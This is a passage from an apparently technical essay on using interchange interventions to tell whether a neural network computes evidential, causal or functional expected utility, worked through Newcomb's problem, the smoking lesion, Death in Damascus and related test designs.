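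Suppose an experimenter takes *p*₁ from a source input where the predictor is right only 1% of the time. In the evidential model, *V*₁ falls from 990,000 to 10,000, *V*₂ stays at 11,000, and the output changes to "both boxes". In the causal model, lowering *q* from 0.99 to 0.01 reduces *V*₁ from 990,000 to 10,000 and *V*₂ from 991,000 to 11,000, so the output stays "both boxes".

A network that ignores probabilities would also keep its answer when *q* changed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a course text on decision theory, points out that the payoff table alone is enough to show that two-boxing has the higher causal expected utility. A network could therefore compare the payoffs in each state without calculating *V*₁ or *V*₂. To rule this out, the experimenter has to swap an expected utility, which a network that only compares payoffs doesn't have. In the causal model, taking *V*₁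 = 892,000 from a source with *r* = 0.9 and putting it into a base with *V*₂ = 109,000 changes the output to "one box".

The evidential and functional models have the same structure in Newcomb's problem, so no swap of the variables in the table can distinguish them. They differ in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at 1,000 and avoiding fatal cancer at 1,000,000, and they show that the evidential and causal models of Newcomb's problem also fit this problem if we rename their variables. The predisposition becomes the lesion, a full box becomes survival, and taking both boxes becomes smoking. The evidential theorist calculates 990,000 for refraining and 11,000 for smoking. The causal theorist calculates 1,000 more for smoking than for refraining. The functional model doesn't fit, because a forecast depends on the agent's decision function and cancer doesn't. The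 functional theorist therefore uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, as the causal theorist does.

The causal theorist can also use a different probability for each act. In an exam example from the same course text, a student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying causes this difference, so she should use both numbers under any of the theories.

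| Problem | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam: the act affects the state | One probability per act | One probability per act | One probability per act |
| Newcomb: a predictor forecasts the act | One probability per act | Same probability for both acts | One probability per act |
| Smoking lesion: a common cause produces both | One probability per act | Same probability for both acts | Same probability for both acts |

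A high-level model that covers all three problems therefore needs a step that determines when the probability may vary with the act, unless it models the evidential theorist. For the causal theorist, this step checks whether the act causes the state. For the functional theorist, it checks whether the state depends on the output of her decision function.

The number of probabilities also depends on how the model describes the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an alternative payoff table for Newcomb's problem, in which the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". One-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong. Two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong.

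| State whose probability the model stores | Evidential: one box, both boxes | Causal: one box, both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The box is full | 0.99, 0.01 | *q*, *q* |
| The prediction is right | 0.99, 0.99 | *q*, 1 − *q* |

The expected utilities are the same as before, but the evidential model now uses one probability for both acts and the causal model uses two. So finding a single probability that a network uses to compute both expected utilities is evidence for the causal calculation only if it is the probability that the box is full.

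The older causal formula has to restrict its states for the same reason. With "right" and "wrong" as the states and 0.99 as the unconditional probability of "right", it gives 990,000 and 11,000, the evidential theorist's numbers. Lewis noticed that the results depend on the choice of states, so he allowed only hypotheses about causal dependence as states. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines the disagreement by this choice. The same sum gives evidential expected utility if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and causal expected utility if they are causally independent.

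### Interventions by the agent and by the experimenter

The do-operator in the causal formula is part of an agent's reasoning about boxes and predictors, while an interchange intervention is an operation an experimenter performs on a network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats interchange interventions as special cases of ordinary do-interventions, so the mathematics is closely related, but the two apply to different causal models.

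The agent's model has variables for acts, forecasts and boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that when their causal theorist, Carl, sets a variable in this model, he changes only a representation in his head. The experimenter compares a model whose variables are activations with an algorithm whose variables are quantities such as *p*₁ and *V*₁. Intervening on the activations or on these quantities need not correspond to anything the agent supposes about its own acts.

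A network that implements the evidential model exactly would pass every interchange test for that model. These tests establish that certain activations cause the network's output, but its calculation is still evidential rather than causal, because it multiplies utilities by conditional probabilities.

Passing the tests for the causal model doesn't guarantee that the network performs a do-operation either. If a prompt states that the box is full with probability 0.3 whatever the agent does, a network can multiply 0.3 by the payoffs for each act. It would match the causal model's *q*, *V*₁ and *V*₂, but the prompt's author would have done the causal reasoning.

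To find out whether the network does this reasoning, the high-level model has to include the steps that produce *q*. Let *z* be the agent's predisposition to take one box or both. The two calculations of the probability of a full box are

conditional: P(full | *a*) = Σ P(*z* | *a*) · P(full | *z*)

interventional: P(full | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*z*) · P(full | *z*)

where the sums run over the two predispositions. P(full | *z*) is 0.99 for a one-boxing predisposition and 0.01 for a two-boxing one in both calculations. The difference lies in the probability of the predisposition. An evidential theorist who considers taking one box raises the probability that she has a one-boxing predisposition from *r* to 1. A causal theorist leaves it at *r*. If a researcher could locate this quantity in a network, then checking whether it changes with the act under consideration would be a more direct test for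 the do-operation than looking for *q* alone.

### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a formal way to tell the theories apart. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A mechanised graph also gives each variable a "mechanism", another variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule.

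For Newcomb's problem, the graph contains these arrows:

Rule → Act → Utility

Rule → Forecasting mechanism → Forecast → Utility

The agent's rule determines her act, and it also affects how the predictor forecasts it. The theories calculate different quantities from this one graph:

- evidential: E[Utility | Act = *a*]
- causal: E[Utility | do(Act = *a*)]
- functional: E[Utility | do(Rule = *d*)]

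Conditioning on the act gives information about the rule, and therefore about the forecast and the money. The operation do(Act = *a*) cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act carries no information about the forecast. With do(Rule = *d*), the agent supposes a different rule, which affects her utility through both the act and the forecast.

This notation makes clear a feature of functional decision theory that doesn't show up in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in one of them if it forecasts that she would take only that box on seeing the money there. An evidential or causal theorist who sees the million compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. In MacDermott and colleagues' formulation, the functional theorist doesn't condition on what she sees but compares whole rules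 for responding to it. With a 99% accurate predictor, there are four rules to consider.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected utility of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | 10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |

She follows the second rule, so she leaves the extra $1,000 behind when she sees the million. A high-level model of this calculation has four expected utilities to compare, while the evidential and causal models each have two. MacDermott and colleagues note that they simplified here, since Yudkowsky and Soares's original theory selects only the act that the decision function returns for the current observation.

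MacDermott and colleagues call a calculation "updateless" if it scores rules without conditioning on observations, and "updateful" if it scores acts and does condition on them. They combine this distinction with evidential, causal and functional calculations to get six theories. They compare these on Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each agent does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

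| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (the standard version) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal (the standard version) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
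| Updateless functional (the standard version) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The six calculations produce only four patterns of choice, because the evidential and functional theories agree on all three problems when both are updateful and when both are updateless. Even a causal theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem if she is updateless.

The updateless causal and functional theories use the same formula but interpret their graphs differently. In a graph of physical causes, changing how one agent's source code compiles has no effect on her twin, so the causal theorist defects. In a "logical-causal" graph, the change applies wherever the code runs, so the twin changes too and the functional theorist cooperates. A high-level model therefore has to include whether the two agents are linked, because the formula alone doesn't distinguish the theories.

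The graphs describe what an agent believes about its situation and which quantity it calculates from those beliefs. They don't specify the order of the arithmetic, so several high-level models can correspond to one formula. Mechanised graphs do indicate what information a network would need. The evidential calculation needs only correlations between acts and outcomes, but the causal one also needs information about what would happen if someone outside the system assigned the acts.

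### Variants of the causal calculation

There is more than one causal calculation to test for. Besides Lewis's version, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Stalnaker's, which uses the probabilities of statements such as "if I took both boxes, the box would be full", and Brian Skyrms's, which calculates an expected utility for each combination of factors outside the agent's influence and then averages the results. These versions make the same recommendations in ordinary cases, but their intermediate variables differ.

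A larger difference is whether *q* should change as the agent notices which way it is leaning. In Newcomb's problem this affects the expected utilities but not the choice. An agent that begins with *r* = 0.5 has *q* = 0.5, which gives expected utilities of 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. As it becomes certain that it will take both boxes, *q* falls to 0.01 and the expected utilities fall to 10,000 and 11,000. The evidential calculation also gives 11,000 for two-boxing, so the two calculations then differ only in the expected utility of one-boxing, which is 990,000 in the evidential calculation and 10,000 in this one.

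In other problems the choice itself depends on whether the agent revises its probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example with a red, a green and a transparent box, of which the agent may take one. A very reliable predictor has filled them as follows:

| Box taken | Red predicted | Green predicted | Transparent predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
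| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the three predictions are equally likely, the red box is worth about £103 on average and the others £100 each. A causal theorist who calculates once takes the red box. But if she is about to take it, she should expect the predictor to have foreseen this, which makes the green box worth more. If she switches entirely to green, the transparent box becomes the best choice. Once she settles on that, all three are worth £100 and she has no reason to switch again.

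She could also revise her probabilities gradually. If she assigns probability two-thirds to red and one-third to green, each of those boxes is worth £110 and the transparent box £100, so she has no reason to favour red over green or to consider the transparent box. The same payoffs and starting beliefs can therefore lead to the red box, the transparent box, or a balance between red and green, depending on how the causal theorist revises *q*.

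Some problems leave the agent with no stable choice. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people well, will wait for him in one of them. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* explains that if the man thinks Death is more likely to be in Damascus, the causal calculation sends him to Aleppo, but being about to go there is strong evidence that Death is waiting in Aleppo. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon names Arntzenius, Joyce and Armendt as champions of building this process of deliberation into the theory. Arntzenius and Joyce hold that deliberation may settle on a probability for each act instead of on a single act. Ahmed and Wedgwood object that it ought to settle on an act.

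A causal decision theorist who calculates once and one who revises her beliefs as she deliberates need different high-level models. The single-pass model has one copy of *q* and one expected utility per act. The model with revision has a new copy of each for every round of deliberation. Swapping the first *q* in that model might not change the output, because later rounds could bring the probabilities back to the same equilibrium. A network can therefore fail the test for the single-pass model and still calculate interventional expected utilities.

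Deliberation can change the evidential calculation too. According to the tickle defence, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has all the evidence her act could give her about the prediction. The probability of a full box is then the same conditional on either act, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that suitable models of deliberation make this defence work in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the defence may not work if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does.

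When the defence works, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, so the evidential theorist calculates the same expected utilities as the causal theorist and makes the same choice. But if the evidential theorist's model stores *p*₁ and *p*₂ separately, an experimenter can still replace *p*₁ with its value from another input and leave *p*₂ unchanged. The experimenter can't make a corresponding swap in the causal theorist's model, because both expected utilities depend on the single variable *q*.

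## Choosing interventions that tell the calculations apart

An evidential and a causal network can answer every test question identically and still respond differently when an experimenter swaps one of their internal probabilities. Whether their outputs differ depends on the inputs the experimenter uses. A distinguishing pair is a base input and a source input for which two candidate algorithms would give different outputs after the same interchange. The experimenter swaps the same activations under both hypotheses, but each hypothesis maps them to a different variable. The evidential hypothesis might map them to *p*₁, the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing, and the causal hypothesis to *q*, the probability that it is full whatever the agent does.

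Geiger, Lu and colleagues used a related but weaker requirement. To study how the language model BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another, they drew 1,000 examples and ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs. They called a pair impactful if the swap changed the hypothesised algorithm's output. When they looked for sets of examples on which BERT matched the algorithm, they required each set to contain at least one impactful pair. Otherwise, a set in which no swap changed the output could count as a success.

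An impactful pair can still fail to rule out a rival algorithm. For example, a network that added its three numbers in a different order passed one of the swaps used to test for the left-to-right algorithm.

### Varying the strength and source of the correlation

A test for decision calculations could keep the payoffs of Newcomb's problem fixed and vary the strength and source of the correlation between the agent's act and the contents of the opaque box. The correlation could come from a predictor who runs a copy of the agent's decision procedure and fills the box if the copy takes one box. It could also come from a gene that inclines people to take one box, if a benefactor has already filled the boxes of people who carry it. Or a lottery could decide whether the box is full, which would remove the correlation.

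The accuracy *A* measures the strength of the correlation. The box is full for a fraction *A* of the people who take one box and empty for the same fraction of those who take both.

| Source of the correlation | Accuracy | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor runs a copy of the agent's procedure | 0.99 | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Shared gene | 0.99 | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
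| Predictor or gene | 0.5 | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| None (lottery) | – | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The question about the copy needs careful wording because, on Neal's argument about simulations, a causal theorist who thinks she might be the copy has a causal reason to take one box. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and cares as much about the original's money as her own. Taking one box causes a gain of $1,000,000 if she is the copy and costs her $1,000 if she is the original. The question could rule out her being the copy by saying that the copy deliberated in a red room and that she is in a blue one, so that she still takes both boxes. If the procedure ignores the colour of the room, the copy's output is still the same as hers, so the functional theorist still takes one box.

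The test should also include accuracies between 0.5 and 0.99. At 0.6, the evidential calculation gives 600,000 for one box and 401,000 for both. Nozick presumed everyone would take both boxes at this accuracy, while Neal thinks many people would take only one. A network that had learned to imitate people's answers might therefore switch from both boxes to one at an accuracy other than 0.5005, where the evidential theorist switches.

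*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests artificial agents against a predictor that reads how likely the agent is to take one box, and varies the predictor's accuracy from 0.5 to 1. With the experiment's payoffs, the best choice switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55, the threshold Neal gives for a large prize ten times the small one. The experiment measured the agents' average reward and how often they took one box. The paper notes that an evidential agent would also take one box when the predictor is accurate, but for a different reason, so the choices alone could not establish which reason applied.

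A network could reproduce any column of the table by looking up its four rows. With the payoffs fixed, it could match the evidential theorist at every accuracy by checking whether the stated accuracy exceeds 0.5005. If the payoffs also varied, the network could use a larger lookup table, so the experimenter still has to intervene on its activations.

### One swap in both directions

Suppose that the base question has a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 and the source question has one with an accuracy of 0.99. On the base, the evidential model calculates 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so it takes both. The experimenter now moves only *p*₁ from the source to the base:

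one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000.

The evidential model switches to taking one box. The expected utility of taking both boxes stays at 501,000, because *p*₂, the probability given two-boxing, keeps its value from the base.

The causal model has only *q* to move, so it still takes both boxes.

The switch to one box rules out the causal model for these activations, but it doesn't establish the evidential one. The answer to the source question was already "one box", so swapping any part of the network that carries the final answer would cause the same switch. Swapping a part that carries the stated accuracy would also cause it, if the network uses that accuracy for both acts.

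Running the swap in the other direction distinguishes these possibilities. With 0.99 as the base and 0.5 as the source, copying only *p*₁ sets the expected payoff of taking one box to 500,000 and leaves that of taking both at 11,000, so the evidential model still answers "one box". Copying the finished answer or the whole accuracy would change the answer to "both boxes".

| What the swapped activations hold | Base 0.5, source 0.99 | Base 0.99, source 0.5 |
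|---|---|---|
| *p*₁, in an evidential network | One box | One box |
| *q*, in a causal network | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The stated accuracy or the finished answer, in a network that answers like an evidential theorist | One box | Both boxes |
| Nothing that affects the output, in a network that answers like an evidential theorist | Both boxes | One box |

More accuracies make the test stricter. After the swap, the evidential model takes one box if

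1,000,000 × source accuracy > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × base accuracy,

which means that the two accuracies must add up to more than 1.001. With a base of 0.3 and a source of 0.6, the model calculates 600,000 for one box and 701,000 for both. It should therefore take both boxes, although an accuracy of 0.6 would be enough for one-boxing in an ordinary question. By testing pairs on either side of this boundary, the experimenter can check whether the network combines the probabilities as the formula requires.

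An experimenter can distinguish evidential from functional calculations by choosing base and source questions in which the correlation has different causes. Suppose the correlation comes from a predictor who runs a copy of the agent in the base question and from a shared gene in the source question. Both have an accuracy of 0.99, and half the population carries the gene. Evidential and functional theorists both take one box in the base question. The experimenter then replaces the base question's two probabilities, one for each act, with those from the source question. The evidential model's probabilities are 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing in both questions, so it still takes one box. The functional model uses 0.5 for both acts in the gene question, which gives expected payoffs of 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing, so it switches to both boxes.

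A part that carries the functional theorist's final answer would produce the same switch. To check for this, the experimenter can swap only the probability for one-boxing. The functional model then calculates 500,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, so it should go back to taking one box.

### A probability that never changes the choice

The causal theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem whatever the value of *q*, so an experimenter who looks only at the choice cannot use these questions to locate *q*. The causal model predicts "both boxes" after every swap, and a network that always takes both boxes matches this prediction. If the experimenter searched for *q* with DAS, almost any rotation would score 100%, including one that swaps activations with no effect on the output.

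A third option solves this. Suppose the agent can take the opaque box, take both boxes, or decline both and receive a guaranteed $600,000. A lottery fills the opaque box with a stated probability.

| Chance of a full box, *q* | One box | Both boxes | Sure sum | Causal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 600,000 | Sure sum |
| 0.7 | 700,000 | 701,000 | 600,000 | Both boxes |

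Moving *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 now changes the causal model's choice from the sure sum to both boxes. The choice switches at *q* = 0.599, where both boxes are worth exactly 600,000. A network that represents only that two boxes pay more than one cannot compute this threshold.

Copying the source's finished answer would also turn "sure sum" into "both boxes" unless the source question offers a different sure sum. If the source offers a sure $800,000, the causal theorist takes it, because both boxes are worth only $701,000, so the answer is "sure sum" on both the base and the source. Copying *q* alone still produces "both boxes", because $701,000 exceeds the $600,000 offered in the base.

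The same pair also distinguishes the causal model from the evidential one, although the two theories agree on every lottery question. If the swapped activations hold *p*₁ and the network stores *p*₂ separately, then after the swap one box is worth 700,000, both boxes are worth 501,000 and the sure sum is 600,000, so the evidential model takes one box.

A network might store the lottery's chance only once because the question gives a single number, but still use separate probabilities when the act is evidence about the box. The experimenter therefore needs both lottery questions and questions where the act and the box are correlated.

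Those questions bring back a difficulty that the lottery avoids, because a lottery's chance doesn't depend on what the agent is inclined to do. If a 99% accurate predictor fills the box only when it forecasts one-boxing, a causal theorist who starts with *q* = 0.7 leans towards taking both boxes. If she then treats this leaning as evidence about the forecast, *q* falls towards 0.01 and the sure sum becomes the better choice. A network that revised its probabilities this way could undo the swap before it answered.

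Death in Damascus needs no third option, because neither act is better in every state. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) assigns 10 units of utility to survival and subtracts 1 unit for fleeing. If *x* is the probability that Death is waiting in Aleppo, staying in Damascus is worth 10*x* and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 9 − 10*x*. A causal theorist who calculates once therefore flees if *x* is below 0.45 and stays if it is higher. However, a causal theorist who keeps revising *x* may never settle on either act, so the lottery questions are easier to interpret.

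### When conditional and interventional probabilities coincide

An evidential theorist who already knows what connects her act with the box has the same probability of a full box for both acts, even if the question describes a strong correlation. In the gene question, if she learns from a test whether she carries the gene, she also learns whether the box is full, and her act adds no further evidence. Her *p*₁ and *p*₂ then both equal the causal theorist's *q*, so she takes both boxes.

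Neal finds this situation in a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle called Cassandra predicts contestants' choices with 99% accuracy. Cassandra has asked one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and the contestant said yes. The contestant knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that her opaque box is empty. Cassandra's overall accuracy is still 99%, but that is no longer the contestant's own probability that the opaque box is full if she takes only that box.

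Another of Neal's examples shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Half the participants decide to use a random device that has them take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half decide to use one that does so with probability 0.2. The predictor knows which group each participant is in but cannot foresee what the device will do. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second, so it is right 80% of the time. For an observer who doesn't know a participant's group, the probability that the box is full is 0.8 if she takes one box and 0.2 if she takes both. A participant who knows she is in the first group knows that the box is full whether she takes one box or both.

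The researcher therefore can't always set *p*₁ in the evidential model to the stated accuracy. If the network represents other information about itself, it could calculate conditional expected utility correctly and still fail a test that uses *p*₁ = 0.99.

The tickle defence extends this point to any agent who knows her own beliefs and desires. Its name comes from an imagined case in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the predictor has filled the box. Her act then gives her no further evidence, because she already knows from the tickle what is in the box. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's self-knowledge always works like this tickle, and philosophers call it a metatickle.

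Khan sets out the argument for the smoking lesion problem, with a gene in place of the lesion. Let *C* mean that the agent has the gene, *A* that she smokes, and *T* a full description of her beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that the gene can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once these are given, the gene makes no further difference:

P(*A* | *T* and *C*) = P(*A* | *T* and not *C*).

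If the agent knows *T* for certain, this reduces to P(*A* | *C*) = P(*A* | not *C*). Independence is symmetric, so P(*C* | *A*) = P(*C* | not *A*). Smoking is no longer evidence of the gene for her, and therefore no longer evidence of cancer, so evidential decision theory recommends smoking if she enjoys it.

In Sjölander's causal model of the smoking lesion problem, an evidential or causal theorist's decision theory and beliefs about the situation completely determine what she does. If the lesion affects neither, it can influence smoking only among people who follow some other rule, so it would have no effect on smoking in a population made up entirely of evidential and causal theorists. An evidential theorist who reads that smokers tend to have the lesion should therefore ask whether the figures come from people who decide as she does.

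David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents but thought this limited its interest, because decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Their choices may depend on something besides their beliefs and desires, or they may not know how strong these are until they act. Huttegger replies that a comparison of decision theories should use the best version of each. He accepts that the defence can fail for an agent who does not see herself as acting with integrity, meaning that she thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice.

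In a different objection, Brian Skyrms granted that the correlation weakens as the agent becomes surer of what she will do, but showed that her deliberation can still stop too early. While she is undecided, *p*₁ is much higher than *p*₂, so she leans towards one box. As she becomes more confident that she will take one box, the two probabilities approach each other. With the standard payoffs, the two acts are equally good when *p*₁ exceeds *p*₂ by 0.001, because a 0.001 chance of $1,000,000 is worth as much as the $1,000 in the transparent box. In Skyrms's model, deliberation stops there, with the agent almost certain that she will take one box.

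Huttegger objects that the agent has no reason to stop learning about herself just because the acts are equally good for a moment. In his model, the correlation keeps shrinking, and she ends up taking both boxes.

Khan shows that Huttegger's solution doesn't carry over straightforwardly to Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whenever *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, but in Death in Damascus the better choice also depends on the value at which the agent's two conditional probabilities that Death is in Aleppo meet. With Khan's payoffs, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4 if they meet at 0.5, while staying is worth 4 and fleeing 5 if they meet at 0.4. The agent's choice can therefore depend on how her self-knowledge removes the correlation, which the tickle defence alone doesn't settle.

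The safest questions for testing a network are ones in which the tickle defence has little force. For example, the predictor could rely on a fact about the agent that she cannot discover by reflecting on her beliefs and desires, and that influences her choice other than through them. An evidential theorist who accepts this still has reason to treat her act as evidence, so *p*₁ and *p*₂ remain different.

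### Inputs that are always equal

If every question in a test gives the agent equal conditional and interventional probabilities, the hypothesis that the network computes one can match perfectly even when the network computes the other. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, illustrates this problem using a small causal model. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. An intermediate variable copies the first input, and the output copies the intermediate variable. The second input has no effect on the output. The post considers only the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two inputs are always equal.

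In the candidate algorithm, an input determines an intermediate variable, which determines the output. Suppose a researcher pairs the algorithm's input with the small model's second input, which has no effect. On the inputs 0, 0, the algorithm and the model both return 0, and if the researcher sets the intermediate variable to 1, both return 1. They match in the same way on 1, 1, so the algorithm meets the post's definition of a causal abstraction even though its input is paired with the wrong variable. On 1, 0, which the researcher did not test, the algorithm predicts 0 and the model returns 1.

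One commenter replied that an abstraction always depends on the range of inputs. For any successful match, someone can construct another low-level model that behaves identically on all the tested inputs and differently on a new one. The post's author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the main point was that even on the tested inputs, the abstraction gives a false account of which input causes the output.

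Another commenter defended explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, because networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. On this view, the algorithm should state explicitly that it applies only when the two inputs are equal. The author replied that this condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation good.

With the condition, a user knows when to trust the algorithm's predictions, which is enough for some purposes. But determining which decision theory a network follows requires knowing which of two quantities it uses, and the condition excludes the cases that would show this.

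For example, suppose that each question in the test with the sure $600,000 reports two figures from earlier rounds: the share of one-boxers whose opaque box was full, and the share of all participants whose opaque box was full. An evidential theorist uses the first to value one-boxing, and a causal theorist uses the second. If the figures are always equal, a network that reads only the first will match an algorithm that reads only the second. Interchange interventions don't help, because if both source figures are 0.7, for instance, they transfer 0.7 under either hypothesis.

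The researcher needs source questions in which the share of full boxes among one-boxers differs from the share among all participants. Suppose that half of the earlier participants took one box and half took both, and that the predictor was right 99% of the time. The box was then full for 99% of one-boxers and for 50% of all participants. If both shares are 50% in the base question, both theorists take the sure $600,000. In the base question, the researcher then replaces the activations that hold the probability for one-boxing with those from the source. If these activations hold the share among one-boxers, one-boxing now has an expected value of $990,000 and the network should choose it. If they hold the overall share, the probability is still 50% and the network should keep the sure sum. The test set needs enough of these pairs for the researcher to score them separately, because failures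 on a few pairs may barely lower the average over all swaps.

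## What matching a logical-counterfactual calculation would require

An experimenter can tell a functional network from an evidential one by swapping the network's probabilities of a full box between a question about a copy and a question about a gene. But a network could pass that test just by having learned to use a separate probability for each act when the question involves a copy, and a single probability when it involves a gene. Whether it calculates logical-counterfactual expected utility depends on how it arrives at those probabilities, so the high-level model has to include the steps that produce them.

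### A variable for the procedure's output

The central variable is *F*, the output the agent supposes its decision procedure returns. *F* determines the act being considered and the behaviour of everything the agent believes runs the same procedure, such as a twin or a simulation inside a predictor, but it has no effect on a gene or a lottery.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between the answers of the two calculators described earlier, but not between their colours. If both happen to be pink, replacing one with a green calculator would leave the other pink. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe the link between two implementations of one function as logical rather than causal.

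The agent sets *F* to each option in turn while comparing them, and produces its final answer afterward. *F* and the final answer are easy to confuse, but swapping the activations that hold a network's final answer changes that answer without changing any expected utility.

*F* also differs from the agent's forecast of its own choice. Fiona, the functional theorist in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, is almost certain that she will take one box and that the box is full. She still values taking both at only $11,000, because she evaluates that option by supposing that her procedure returns "both boxes". Changing her self-forecast therefore doesn't change her expected utilities, whereas the causal theorist's expected utilities do depend on her self-forecast. If a guaranteed $600,000 is added as another option, raising the self-forecast for one-boxing from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the causal theorist's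 choice from the guaranteed sum to both boxes, while Fiona takes one box in either case.

Testing for *F* itself is difficult because, when the model evaluates one-boxing, *F* is "one box" on every question, so no source input supplies a different value. The experimenter can solve this by changing the order of the options. Suppose the base question lists one box, both boxes and a sure $600,000, in that order, and a copy of the agent fills the opaque box with 99% reliability. The source question lists both boxes first and one box second. The experimenter then moves the supposition about the first-listed option from the source to the base.

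| What the swapped activations control | Value of the first-listed option after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The act and the copy's behaviour, as *F* does | 11,000 | Sure sum |
| The act alone | 991,000 | First-listed option |
| The copy's behaviour alone | 10,000 | Sure sum |
| Nothing | 990,000 | First-listed option |

Without a swap, the answer to both questions is "one box", so if the network switches to the sure sum after a swap, it cannot be copying the source's answer. To test whether the activations hold *F* or only the copy's behaviour, the experimenter can raise the sure sum to $990,500 and swap the suppositions about both box options at once. If the activations hold *F*, the two options trade values and the sure sum is still worth the most. If they hold only the copy's behaviour, the second option becomes "take both boxes while the copy takes one", which is worth $991,000,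 and the network should choose it.

The same swap should have less effect when the correlation comes from a gene. If 70% of people carry the gene and so have a full box, the functional decision theorist values one box at $700,000 and both at $701,000. Changing *F* for the first-listed option raises its value by $1,000, and the sure $600,000 remains the worst choice. An evidential network's value for that option would fall from $990,000 to $11,000, as it does when the correlation comes from a copy, and the network would switch to the sure $600,000.

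### Supposing what cannot happen

There is no agreed algorithm for working out what follows from setting *F* because a decision procedure is a fixed function. If it returns "one box" on a certain question, then supposing that it returns "both boxes" on that question contradicts a mathematical fact, just as supposing that 2 + 2 = 5 does.

Ordinary conditional probability doesn't help. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of itself gives probability zero to every act it won't perform, so it can't condition on those acts. Adding randomness creates a different problem. Suppose an agent will take the best act only if a cosmic ray strikes its hardware. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset. It could therefore rank the best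 act below a worse one, although the damage has nothing to do with what the act would achieve.

Philosophers often evaluate a supposition by imagining the world most like ours in which it is true. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) doubts that this works for mathematics. He argues that a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 either has different mathematics throughout, and so different laws of nature, or contains a contradiction, from which every statement follows. An agent could not use either world to work out what is in the box.

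Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent suppose that it uses a different function, rather than that its own function has a different output. They reject this because the predictor has studied the agent's actual function. The agent would still have to imagine the predictor's forecast changing to match the replacement, which is the same problem.

They regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when somebody is predicting them and take it into account. This is decent evidence that useful heuristics exist, but an experimenter needs one written as an algorithm before she can compare it with a network.

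### Graphs that somebody else has drawn

Yudkowsky and Soares want an operator that takes any logical statement and updates the agent's beliefs to a scenario where that statement is true. They don't know how to define one, so they give Fiona a graph of what depends on what. In her graph for Newcomb's problem, *F* affects the payoff through both her act and the prediction. They call inferring such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the theory, and are unsure whether Pearl's framework for causal graphs is adequate for it.

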